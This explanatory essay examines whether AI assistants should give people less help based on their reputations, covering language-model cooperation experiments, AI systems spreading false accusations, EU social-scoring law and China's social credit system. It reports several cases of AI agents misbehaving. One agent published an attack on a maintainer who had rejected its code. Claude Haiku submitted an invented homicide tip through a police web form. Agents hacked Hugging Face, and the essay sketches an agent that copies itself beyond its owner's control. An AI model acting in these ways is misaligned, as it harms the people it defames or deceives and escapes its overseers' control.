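| A contract that attaches payments to actions | 0.80 |

Reputation was therefore about half as effective as repeated play. All of these arrangements can in theory support full cooperation, so the differences come from how the models used them.

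When given reputation information, the models defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. Oddly, they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. Their explanations for their choices never mentioned reciprocity, and 58% mentioned uncertainty about what the other player would do.

Refusing partners with bad records can also start chains of refusals, as happens under image scoring. Tewolde and colleagues didn't measure how much of the lost cooperation came from such chains, but the models behaved in a way that can produce them.

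The longer records showed whom each player had defected against, so in theory agents could solve this problem by using them to follow a standing norm. But to do so, an agent had to trace who was good at each point in a nested list of matches, and the list went back only three rounds. If the original offence was older than that, the record no longer showed that a later refusal was justified.

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that the extra information did more harm than good, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. Almost two thirds of the drop from 0.32 to 0.23 came from one game, in which an investor decides whether to trust a partner who can keep all the returns. In the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers compared short and long records under five combinations of settings, and the long records did worse in three and better in two. Showing two past rounds led to more cooperation than showing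 three, but showing four did no worse than three. These results fit a model that gains little from the additional history, and they are weaker evidence that the history does harm.

There are several possible reasons why ALIGN's agents cooperated so much more:

- ALIGN's agents read opinions, while those in CoopEval read raw records of moves labelled "A0" and "A1" and had to work out what counted as good behaviour. When the researchers behind ALIGN replaced its messages with ones and zeros, several models cooperated less even if everybody knew that 1 meant good.
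- In ALIGN, all the agents in a population ran on the same model and probably reasoned alike. CoopEval mixed six versions, one of which, GPT-4o, sometimes chose at random in order to stay unpredictable.
- ALIGN's prompts told agents to be far-sighted. CoopEval's told them to maximise their total points, and said that their actions might influence later partners.

The last difference could matter a lot. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, reminded two models that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total. In repeated play, the reminder made Qwen3-8B much better at telling generous partners from exploitative ones, widening the gap between its cooperation rates with the two groups from 53 to 80 percentage points. The reminder didn't improve Llama 3.1 8B.

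The length of the game is a less convincing explanation. In CoopEval the chance of another round was 80%, which gives the future less weight than in ALIGN, but repeated play worked well at the same 80%. When Tewolde and colleagues raised the chance to 90% in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that saw only their partner's record cooperated slightly less, although a longer future should have made a good reputation more valuable. No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

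Two earlier studies also differ from ALIGN in ways that mean any cooperation in them might owe something to initial altruism or to the models' general inclination to cooperate. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* reports that RepuNet, a 2025 reputation system for language-model agents, started with some altruistic agents in the population. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes gave agents information about other agents' dealings in games of fixed length, where purely self-interested players would never cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues add that each model in this study played only against copies of itself.

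### How far help varies with a stranger's score

Jung and colleagues measured more directly how much a stranger's reputation affects whether a model helps. They tested five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, and Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3-8B, Olmo 3 7B Think and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 from 2025. Each model played a thousand separate one-round prisoner's dilemmas against strangers. In each game, it saw the stranger's recent moves and a public image score from −5 to +5.

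The three reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with strangers who had high scores (+3 to +5) than with those who had low scores (−5 to −3). For Llama and Gemma, which had ordinary instruction training, the difference was 37 points. The histories didn't show whom the stranger had defected against, so the models couldn't distinguish justified defections from unjustified ones.

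In half of the rounds, the prompt said that the model's choice would go on its public record, and in the other half that the choice was anonymous. The public record raised cooperation by 12 points in the reasoning models and by 4 points in the others. So the stranger's reputation affected these models' choices much more than their own reputation did.

Jung and colleagues also report that when models knew nothing about the stranger, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the others 20%. These figures come from a set of only ten trials, too few to establish whether a bad score lowers help below what an unknown person would get or a good score raises it above that. The difference matters for an assistant because giving extra help to people with good reputations is easier to defend than withholding ordinary help from people with bad ones.

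Of these experiments, the anonymous rounds come closest to testing an assistant that uses other people's reputations without seeking one of its own. Cooperation in these rounds generally rose with the stranger's score, even though a purely self-interested player would always defect because the game ends after one round and nobody will find out.

A fixed considerateness weight can't explain this pattern. In this game, if the stranger cooperates, the model gives up 2 points by cooperating and the stranger gains 3. If the stranger defects, the model gives up 1 and the stranger gains 4. A model that put the same weight on everyone would cooperate with a likely defector at any weight above 1/4, but with a likely cooperator only at a weight above 2/3. It would therefore be at least as willing to help strangers with low scores as those with high scores. The models were instead more willing to help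 strangers with high scores, as they would be if their weight rose with reputation.

But they may have no such weight. Models are trained on many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, where the standard advice is to return cooperation for cooperation, and they may have followed that advice in a one-round game where it brings them nothing. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by changing the stakes. A model that gives moderate weight to people with bad reputations would start helping them once the benefit became large enough, while a model that follows a rule about scores would keep refusing.

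Repeating these tests on newer models would also be useful, because none of the four studies includes a model released in 2026, and Pires and colleagues found that one version of a model can judge very differently from the next.

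## How false reputations of real people arise and persist in AI systems

In these experiments, researchers decided who had a good or bad reputation and told the models. An assistant that deals with real people has to rely instead on what it learned in training, what it can look up, and what other people or agents report. Any of these can be wrong. Language models also hallucinate, meaning they make things up, including about real people.

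### How a false claim gets in

Mark Walters, a radio host in the US state of Georgia, sued OpenAI in 2023 over a summary of a legal complaint that ChatGPT wrote for a journalist, Frederick Riehl. The summary said the complaint accused Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group as its chief financial officer. Walters had never held that post, and the complaint contained no such accusation. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese article on what to do when an AI accuses you of a crime, covers this case and four other disputes.

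Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Australia, had reported a bribery scandal, but ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits and said he had gone to prison. A false claim that grows out of a true connection may be harder to notice than a complete invention, because anyone who checks quickly will find Hood's name linked to the scandal.

A system can also attach one person's history to another. James Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the Apple TV series *Black Bird* dramatised his story. He is suing Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. When somebody asked about his net worth, Google allegedly answered that the name "refers to a criminal, not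 a celebrity with a known net worth." These allegations are unproven, but if they are accurate, the software may have confused him with somebody else in the same story. The same kind of mistake can happen to people who merely share a name.

Sometimes the accusation is deliberate. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change to the code. Willison (2026) writes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated, that Shambaugh closed it, and that the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected* reports that the agent behind the account had researched his background before writing the post.

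The post said that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Nobody disputes that he turned the code down, but there is disagreement about whether he had a good reason. The same question arises when Ann refuses to help Bob. Correcting factual errors would not settle an accusation of this kind.

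It isn't certain how autonomously the agent acted. The Decoder, relying on Shambaugh's account, calls it fully autonomous. 404 Media calls it an "alleged" agent and points out that people had often posed as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post could harm Shambaugh's reputation either way.

An agent can also make a false report with no apparent hostility. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved homicide and included a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which names nobody. The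 model left the fields for its name and contact details empty.

The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the website had never forwarded it to them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). So the tip gave nobody a false reputation. But the model had invented a witness, and the message would have been an accusation if it had named someone. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among the behaviours it found, and says the cases had minimal real-world impact. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

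### Where the claim is kept

A false claim can keep appearing even if nobody has written it down. A language model produces its answers from numerical parameters set during training. If those parameters link a person's name to a crime, the model can generate the accusation in different words each time somebody asks. Keene's complaint quotes several versions, including one from June 2026 that placed him in Butner, North Carolina. These versions could have come from the model's parameters, or from a system that kept misreading the same web pages.

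Other claims are published on web pages. An assistant that searches the web can find the post about Shambaugh even if its training data didn't include it. Taking the post down would stop new searches from finding it, but wouldn't remove copies on other sites or change models that had already learned from it.

Agents that work for long periods may also keep notes on the people they deal with. No experiment described here tracks a false note about a real person, but Wu and Silva's *Gossip Agents* gives an idea of how slowly a mistake can fade. If an agent that gives its old opinion a weight of 0.9 rates Ben at 1, the highest score, and then wrongly records one bad act, his rating falls to 0.8. Each good act the agent sees after that closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, so Ben needs seven to undo half the damage.

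A false note can also persist because it leads an agent to avoid Ben. The agent then won't see how he behaves, so it has no reason to revise the note.

Ben can regain a good reputation by helping somebody, but a real person like Walters can't disprove a false claim of embezzlement by doing good deeds later. Somebody has to find the claim and withdraw it.

The length of time that false claims last therefore matters as much as how often they arise. Suppose that a fraction a of people without a false record acquire one each year, and that each record lasts T years on average. In the long run, the share of people with a false record is

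aT / (1 + aT)

If one person in 1,000 acquires a false record each year and each record takes a year to remove, about 0.1% of people have one at any time. If removal takes 20 years, about 2% do, even though the systems make no more mistakes. These rates are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real ones.

### How the claim is passed on

Krueger and Osler (2025) argue in *AI gossip* that chatbots can gossip as well as hallucinate. Some writers had already described chatbots' false statements as "bullshit", meaning text that looks like a statement of fact but is produced without concern for whether it is true. Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot can gossip about somebody even without that concern.

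Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* reporter, had written about how emotionally manipulative chatbots can be. According to the University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, he then found chatbots describing his writing as sensational and accusing him of being unscrupulous. No document can disprove judgements like these, so they are harder to correct than the false claim that Hood went to prison for bribery, which court records can refute.

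Krueger and Osler are particularly concerned about gossip that passes from one AI system to another. As summarised in VICE's *AI Chatbots Are Sharing Rumors About Real People, and There's No Oversight*, they reason that people tend to stop repeating a rumour when it becomes implausible, but bots may not, so a claim can become harsher as it moves between them through shared training data and connected networks. This is a philosophical argument about what could happen and doesn't measure how often it does. The agents in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* resisted false criticism, but they could check it against their own dealings with the agent concerned.

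Repetition can make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose an agent initially thinks there is a 1% chance that Ben committed a fraud, and that a report of fraud is 10 times as likely to appear if he did as if he didn't. One report raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a probability of about 9%. Three independent reports would raise it to 91%. If two of the three reports repeat the first, they add no evidence, so the probability should stay at 9%. An agent that mistakes the copies for independent reports will put it at 91%, even though all three come from one source.

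Copies are often hard to recognise because the origin of a claim gets lost. The Philadelphia police objected that the model had presented fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide. Keene alleges that Google attributed his supposed life sentence to Wikipedia, although the Wikipedia article did not contain that claim. A second system that relied on the attribution could repeat the claim as Wikipedia's.

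Journalists can add errors of their own. Ars Technica, a technology news site, withdrew its article about the Shambaugh incident because it contained quotations that an AI had fabricated. An agent that had already copied the quotations into its notes might never learn of the withdrawal.

### Why the claim is hard to remove

Several people and one company have taken legal action. The table shows where the five disputes that 報新聞 followed stood on 15 November 2026, or in mid-October in Keene's case.

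| Who complained, and about which company | Alleged false claim | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters, OpenAI | He embezzled money | The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025; no reported appeal |
| Robby Starbuck, Meta | He took part in the US Capitol riot of January 2021 | The parties settled in August 2025 |
| Robby Starbuck, Google | He committed sexual assault | Google failed to end the case in July 2026, so it continues |
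| Wolf River Electric, Google | A state attorney general was suing the company | A federal court returned the case to a state court in January 2026; no reported ruling on the claim itself |
| James Keene, Google | He was serving a life sentence for murder | A judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
| Brian Hood, OpenAI | He went to prison for bribery | He threatened to sue in 2023 but didn't |

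No court had held a company liable in any of these disputes, but that doesn't mean the companies' systems were accurate. The court in Walters's case ruled for OpenAI partly because Riehl hadn't believed the answer, Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent, and he hadn't proved any harm.

These reasons would apply differently if the reader had been an AI agent. Riehl doubted the summary, but an agent deciding how much help to give Walters might have accepted it. Walters would also have found it harder to prove harm, because a person who gets slightly worse service from an assistant may never find out why. Wolf River, a solar company, could at least estimate its alleged losses from Google's statements, at $24.7 million for 2024.

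Public figures in the United States also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. This standard is awkward to apply to text that no person wrote. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, discusses how Starbuck, a conservative activist, hopes to prove actual malice against Google, partly with information that the company's own chatbot allegedly revealed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Google failed to have the case dismissed. That ruling didn't decide whether the statements were false or whether Google was responsible for them.

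Reporting false statements to the company doesn't always stop them either. Keene says he warned Google that its statements were wrong, and alleges that AI Overviews kept showing false claims about him until at least late September 2026, 16 months after the first ones he cites. Google had not responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny reported on it.

The false accusation against Keene is hard to remove partly because a trained model, unlike a database, has no separate entry for him that a company could delete. The company can retrain the model, which is expensive, or filter its answers. A filter that blocks one sentence will miss the same accusation in other words, while one that blocks every mention of Keene will also remove true information about him and about anyone else with his name. Rights of correction, which are among the possible limits on reputation-based care, have to deal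 with these technical problems.

A correction by one company also leaves everyone else's systems unchanged. According to The Decoder, Shambaugh warned that attacks like the one on him could harm people when they apply for jobs. An employer's software might find such a post long after the operator had stopped running the agent that wrote it, and the applicant might not know that the software had found it.

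Lawsuits are a poor guide to how common false reputations are in AI systems, because people can sue only over claims they have discovered. There is little other evidence. Matias (2026) was still asking in November of that year whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment.

### When many agents run the same model

Many assistants built by different companies run on the same underlying model, so their opinions of a person may agree without any gossip. If the model is wrong about Ben, the assistants used by a bank, a shop and an employer could all make the same mistake. This is an inference from how the systems work, since none of the cases or experiments above measures how often it happens.

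Suppose each assistant has a probability p of wrongly refusing to help Ben, and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two assistants. If the first one wrongly refuses him, the chance that the second does too is

p + r(1 − p)

With p = 2%, that chance is 2% if the errors are independent, 51% if r is one half, and 100% if the assistants always make the same mistakes. The average number of wrongful refusals is the same in all three cases, as it was when people shared a single record. But Ben can usually get around an independent error by asking somebody else. Both assistants refuse him in one case in 2,500 if their errors are independent, and in one case in 50 if their errors are identical.

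People are also less likely to notice an error when assistants share it. If Dan refuses Ben but Cora thinks well of Ben, their disagreement suggests that one of them may be wrong. But if both rely on the same model, Cora's assistant will agree that Ben deserved the refusal. This agreement is weak evidence that the assistants are right because their judgments, like copied reports, are not independent.

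Assistants that share a model won't always agree. Pires and colleagues found that changing the names or wording of a story could change how the same model judged an act, and two assistants may have different instructions or notes. More consistent models would treat people more evenly, but would also repeat their mistakes more reliably. For example, if a model is slightly harsher on people with names like Ada's, she would face that disadvantage with every assistant that uses it.

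Using a variety of models would protect people from errors that only one model makes, but it would help less with errors that the models share. Two companies can train different models on the same false article, and any assistant that can search the web can find the post about Shambaugh.

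## Whether reputation-based care by AI agents amounts to social scoring

Even if everything an assistant has recorded about Ben is true, treating him worse because of it may be wrong or illegal. The European Union bans some AI systems that do this as "social scoring", a term people also often use for China's system of blacklists and credit records.

### The European ban

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and Article 5 lists the practices that are banned outright. Article 5(1)(c), on social scoring, applies if three conditions hold:

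1. Somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

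According to the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a score can be a number, a ranking or a label. A "bad" reputation is therefore a score, and so is a considerateness weight of 0.1 if it is based on such a reputation. Volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules all count as social behaviour, so refusing to help a stranger surely does too. The ban on social scoring doesn't require measurable harm, as long as the person fares worse than others. It covers companies as well as governments, even if one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. The ban could therefore still apply to a company whose assistant relied on reports about Ada written by other agents.

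The phrase "over a certain period of time" excludes a single rating in one specific setting. An image score clearly meets this condition because it adds up many acts. Stern judging meets it less clearly, because its label depends only on the donor's latest act and the recipient's reputation. But the Commission wants regulators to consider all the circumstances to prevent evasion of the ban, and a company whose agent updated such labels for months would have a weak argument that the condition was not met.

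Almost any AI agent that tracks people's reputations and helps them accordingly will therefore meet the first two conditions. Its legality depends on the third condition, which the Commission illustrates with examples. A city would break the law if it scored residents' trustworthiness and withdrew benefits from people who volunteered too little or returned library books late. An insurer may charge a driver more if a device in the car records speeding, provided the increase is proportionate to the risk. An online shop may offer faster refunds to customers who rarely return goods, because everyone else can still use the standard process.

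The shop resembles an assistant that gives everybody ordinary help and gives people with good reputations something extra. However, the Commission says that rewards can also fall under the ban because they imply less favourable treatment of everyone else, and it gives priority for housing as an example. Housing is scarce, so moving Ann up the queue moves Bob down, while a quick refund for Ann takes nothing from him. Extra help from an assistant would be more like the refund if there were enough computing power for everybody, and more like housing if people had to wait their turn.

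The EU AI Act's ban on social scoring has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed some other obligations, but *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?* explains that it reversed nothing already in force and added two banned practices concerning AI-generated sexual material. The new bans took effect on 2 December. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine for breaking them at €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to social scoring.

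Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices. Scoring systems that fall outside the ban may still count as high-risk and so carry duties such as human oversight and transparency, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Under the amended timetable, though, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act won't apply until December 2027.

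The guidelines aren't binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. None of the Commission's examples of social scoring involves an assistant that cares more about some people than others, so whether the ban covers such an assistant is a matter of interpretation.

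### China's social credit system

China's social credit system is mostly a collection of records, blacklists and penalties run by courts and government departments, and much of it concerns whether companies follow regulations. Contrary to popular belief, there is no single national score that rates each citizen on everything they do and decides what they can have.

For individuals, the most controversial part is the courts' blacklist of people who evade judgments in bad faith, for example by refusing to pay a debt. People on the list can't fly, take high-speed trains, stay in expensive hotels or send their children to expensive private schools. Some local governments have also tried out voluntary scores for residents, with small rewards such as cheaper bus fares or borrowing library books without a deposit.

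A bad record with one authority can lead to penalties from others, a practice known as joint sanctions. According to *以更有效的激励机制促进诚实守信* (2026), an editorial in the business news outlet 第一财经, people and companies classed as seriously dishonest can face limits or bans on government funding, tax breaks, issuing shares or bonds, official awards and public-sector jobs.

Recent reforms have extended China's social credit system and set limits on it. In March 2025, the State Council and the Communist Party published a guideline with 23 measures, calling for a system that covers all types of entities and is integrated into all aspects of social and economic development. Interesse, in *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, describes expanding blacklists in industries such as real estate and internet services. But MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that the same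 guideline strictly prohibits using private or non-credit information in credit evaluations.

In March 2026, China's economic planning agency and central bank published a national list of penalties. According to 第一财经, the list was meant to stop departments and local governments from widening the penalties, and to keep one lapse from affecting somebody for life. A second list followed in November, with more than 200 rewards for 25 categories of people and organisations with good records. Some of the rewards come from airlines, banks and internet companies, so a good record with a government department can bring perks from an unrelated business.

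Since April 2026, new rules have also governed "credit repair", through which people and companies can recover from a bad record. Accounts differ on what happens to the record. *Corporate reputation in China*, by the law firm CMS, says that a successful application removes it and that credit platforms can no longer use or share it. But *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026), an article in the state newspaper 经济日报, says that true repair never deletes the history and only changes its status from "not repaired" to "repaired". The difference would matter to Ben if an AI agent read his file, because a record marked "repaired" would still show that he once broke his word.

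China still has no national law on social credit. The government published a draft in November 2022, but in January 2026 NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* listed the law as not enacted. CMS reports an April 2026 plan for a unified evaluation of credit status, but it covers companies.

The real system therefore combines less information than the popular picture suggests. However, joint sanctions still carry a bad record from one part of life into another without an overall score. Some of these connections are easy to defend, since someone who refuses to pay a debt has less claim to luxury hotels. The connection between unpaid debts and official awards is looser. AI agents that shared a blacklist could likewise spread the consequences of a single act across many services, even if none of them calculated a score.

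### Ratings on online platforms

The Commission treats users' ratings of a driver or host on an online platform as generally outside the ban, because they only add up people's opinions of a service. Such ratings could fall under the ban if an AI system combined them with other information to evaluate the person. An assistant that used Ben's rating as a driver to decide how hard to look for a flat for him would come close to doing this.

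Ratings on these platforms tend to be inflated, with most close to the maximum. A driver with nine ratings of 5 and one of 1 averages 4.6, which looks excellent on a five-point scale but may be low compared with other drivers. An agent that took the scale literally would think well of nearly everyone, while one that compared drivers with each other might penalise Ben heavily for a single angry passenger.

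People may also hold back criticism because they fear retaliation. On eBay, some sellers gave bad ratings to buyers who had complained about them, and in 2008 the company stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Most models of indirect reciprocity leave this problem out by assuming that people risk nothing when they report what someone else did.

Prejudice is harder to detect. A passenger who dislikes a driver's accent can give him two stars without explaining why, and an agent that sees only the average can't tell that rating from a complaint about his driving. Having a language model rate drivers instead wouldn't necessarily help, since Pires and colleagues found that changing the names in a story changed language models' verdicts.

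### Which features come from indirect reciprocity itself

The table compares what indirect reciprocity requires with China's system and with a hypothetical AI assistant whose considerateness weight depends on reputation.

| Feature | Does indirect reciprocity require it? | China's system in 2026 | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging people by how they treat others | Yes | Partly; much of it concerns debts and regulations | Yes |
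| Long-lasting records | No | Yes, with a procedure for repair | Depends on its notes and training |
| Penalties in unrelated contexts | No | Yes, through joint sanctions | Likely if it does many different jobs |
| One overall score | No | Not for individuals nationally | Depends on its design |
| Penalties for association | Only under some norms | Some, such as the limit on private schools | Depends on the norm it follows |
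| Secrecy | No | Authorities publish some blacklists | Likely unless it gives reasons |
| No way to appeal | No | People can apply for repair | Likely unless the operator offers one |

Only judging people by how they treat others is essential. European law doesn't forbid such judgements in themselves, so the other features matter more.

How long an assistant keeps a record of a refusal affects whether the penalty is proportionate. In the basic donation game, Ada's refusal deprives Ben of 5, and her bad reputation then deprives her of 5 on average. The penalty matches the harm because she can regain a good reputation the next time she is a donor. If an assistant kept the record through her next 20 requests, each worth 5 to her, and refused them all, she would lose 100 for the same act.

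Under stern judging, people also suffer for helping somebody with a bad reputation, as Carl did when he helped Bob. Carl chose to help, so this isn't strictly guilt by association, but many people can't choose whom they help. Suppose a prison nurse treats everyone who comes to her, and 80% of her patients have bad reputations. Even if observers agree about all the patients and make no errors, stern judging will give her a bad reputation after 80% of her acts. Under simple standing, she would always keep a good one. Stern judging would also give people like her a reason to avoid patients with bad reputations. The Act's explanatory text warns that social scoring can lead to the exclusion of certain groups.

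Some group norms harm people who did nothing to deserve it. Wei and colleagues' three-player norms, for example, harm the good members of a group that has one bad member.

Secrecy, by contrast, undermines the reason for having reputations. If Ada doesn't know that an assistant will treat her worse for refusing Ben, she gets less help, but the prospect can't influence her behaviour. The Commission expects companies to be able to show regulators how a scoring system works and what data it uses, but that alone wouldn't tell Ada what she had done to lower her score.

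Secrecy may also be hard to avoid with language models, because they don't need to store a score. A model might read that Ada refused to help Ben and then put less effort into answering her. It is unclear whether this counts as a "social score" under the Act. An investigator would find no number or label, and would have to test whether the model treated people differently when only their reputations differed. Jung and colleagues' experiments with strangers' scores provide a possible method.

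### The arguments on each side

One reason to regard reputation-based care as social scoring is that AI agents operate at scale. Suppose 30% of the people and agents Ada depends on know that she refused to help Ben, and refuse to help her as a result. She then loses 1.5 on average each time she needs help worth 5. If they all start using assistants that share this information, she loses 5 each time. Her penalty has more than tripled, though nobody decided that her offence deserved it.

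The larger penalty also isn't needed to make Ada behave well. In the simplest model, she already does better by helping if more than a fifth of the other assistants would know about a refusal, so an assistant that tells all of them could punish her far more than necessary.

What the agents control also matters. If a shop's AI assistant is unhelpful, Ben can go to another shop, but he may have only one benefits office or hospital. The Commission says that scoring by public bodies can have serious consequences partly because people depend on public services, and adds that scoring by private companies can do similar harm. When many services use the same underlying model, Ben may be refused everywhere even if he has a choice of companies.

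On the other hand, people often decide whom to trust by looking at past behaviour. Employers ask for references, and lenders check whether applicants have missed payments or repaired their finances. The Act's ban does not cover lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, and the Commission lists credit scoring and fraud checks as practices that can be legal. Ignoring people's records would also harm others, such as the next person Bob cheats. The Commission acknowledges that scoring can have benefits, including encouraging good behaviour, which is the main purpose of indirect reciprocity.

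Many agents would also have narrow jobs and separate records. If a shop's assistant refuses Bob a refund without proof of purchase because he cheated the shop before, that is only direct reciprocity. A market's assistant uses indirect reciprocity when it warns sellers about buyers who don't pay, but the information stays in the context it came from. Bob can still find work, rent a flat and get medical advice. Neither arrangement looks much like the systems the ban was written to prevent.

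These are good arguments for letting agents use records to predict what people will do, but much weaker arguments for letting agents care less about people. Reputation-based care changes how much weight an agent gives a person's welfare, which prediction doesn't require. A lender that sees Bob's missed payments can lower its estimate of how likely he is to repay while still giving his welfare the same weight as anybody else's.

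Suppose Bob asks an assistant for a loan and then asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. An assistant with a fixed weight might refuse the loan because he has missed payments before, but it would check the medicines as carefully as it would for Ann. An assistant that gave Bob a lower weight might check them less carefully, although his missed payments have nothing to do with his health. The lower weight affects whatever he asks for, so it penalizes him in unrelated contexts unless the designer confines it to one context.

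A general-purpose assistant that kept records of people's conduct and gave less weight to those with bad reputations in all its work would therefore closely fit the Commission's description of social scoring. An agent that used relevant records for one legitimate task generally wouldn't, provided the consequences were proportionate. The assistant's weights could still make a legal difference between these two cases. With weights of 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, people with bad reputations would still get any help worth more than ten times the burden of giving it. That would be easier to defend as proportionate than refusing to help them at all, but the objection about unrelated contexts would remain.

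### Scoring AI agents instead of people

Article 5(1)(c) protects natural persons and groups of them, so a reputation system for AI agents is normally outside the ban. *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026) calls for an "AI credit system". Lopez founded the AI Rights Institute, which works on legal and economic frameworks for AI accountability, and wrote after California sued OpenAI over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by about 700 of OpenAI's agents. California knew whom to sue because the agents belonged to OpenAI, but Lopez is concerned about an agent that copies itself to a rented server, pays its own bills and no longer has an identifiable owner. According to Lopez, nobody has documented such an agent yet, but current technology would allow it.

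A bad reputation could still deter an agent like this if it needed other agents or people to deal with it, but the agent might be able to start again under another name. If newcomers begin with a good reputation and a good reputation is worth 5, an agent with a bad one gains by changing its identity whenever it loses less than 5 by doing so. The Linux Foundation, an open-source software organisation, launched the Agent Name Service as a project in November 2026 to help people trace agents to whoever is behind them. The service is modelled on the domain name system for websites. Without reliable identities, donors might have to treat every unfamiliar agent as bad, which would be much harsher if they did the same to people.

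Scores for agents can also affect the people who use them. If Ada's assistant has a bad reputation and other agents refuse to deal with it, Ada may lose a booking or a job interview. According to the Commission, scores for companies are generally outside the ban, but a score may fall under it if it combines evaluations of employees' behaviour and directly affects those employees. By the same reasoning, a score based on what Ada told her assistant to do could count as a score for Ada.

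Her assistant might also have a bad reputation because of a fault in its model. If other agents then refused to help any assistant built on that model, all the model's users would lose that help, including those who had never asked it to do anything wrong.

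## Limits that could be set on reputation-based care

Limits on reputation-based care have to balance two kinds of mistake. An assistant that refuses to help anyone with a bad reputation will wrong some innocent people, like the users whose assistants run on a faulty model, but one that is equally considerate to everyone can be exploited, for instance by a borrower who never repays.

### When a bad report justifies refusing

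Suppose an assistant reads a report that somebody exploits others. Let p be the chance that the report is right, L the loss from helping an exploiter, and H the harm of refusing an innocent person. Helping leads to an expected loss of p × L, and refusing leads to an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The assistant should therefore withhold help only if

p × L > (1 − p) × H

The chance p can be surprisingly low. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are exploiters, and a reputation system correctly flags 19 of them (95%) but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 innocent people (5%). Only 19 of the 68 flagged people are exploiters, so p is about 28%, and L must be more than 49/19 (about 2.6) times H. The table applies the same calculation to other evidence.

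| What the assistant knows | Chance that the person is an exploiter | Refuse only if L exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The system has not flagged them | 0.1% | 931 × H |
| Nothing | 2% | 49 × H |
| One bad report | 28% | 2.6 × H |
| Two independent bad reports | 88% | 0.14 × H |

A single report changes the decision only when L is between 2.6 and 931 times H. Bob's question about whether two medicines are safe together falls below that range, because refusing could injure an innocent person and answering would give an exploiter almost nothing. The assistant should therefore answer it no matter who asks.

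Above the range, it should refuse everybody. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, uses similar reasoning for some decisions that don't depend on reputation. It asks Claude to imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and to choose the best response to all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million would cause harm, and accept others even if most senders have bad intentions, because they could do little harm.

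The share of exploiters isn't fixed, though. If assistants never refuse, people can gain by exploiting them, and more may try it. With 10% exploiters, one bad report raises p to 68%, and refusing makes sense once L is about half of H.

H also depends on what other assistants do. If Ben can easily get the same help elsewhere, a shop's refusal might cause him a harm of only 1, so the shop's loss from helping an exploiter would have to exceed 2.6. If every other assistant has read the same report and refuses him too, he loses the full 5, and that threshold rises to 12.9.

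### A minimum of care

A designer could guarantee everyone some help regardless of reputation. This would protect innocent people where a wrongful refusal does the most harm, such as in an emergency.

Anthropic sets a minimum of this kind to protect users from the companies that build products on Claude. Whatever those companies instruct, Claude should by default refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. It should also treat them with basic dignity and tell them what it can't help with. An innocent person who knows about a refusal can look for help elsewhere, which reduces H.

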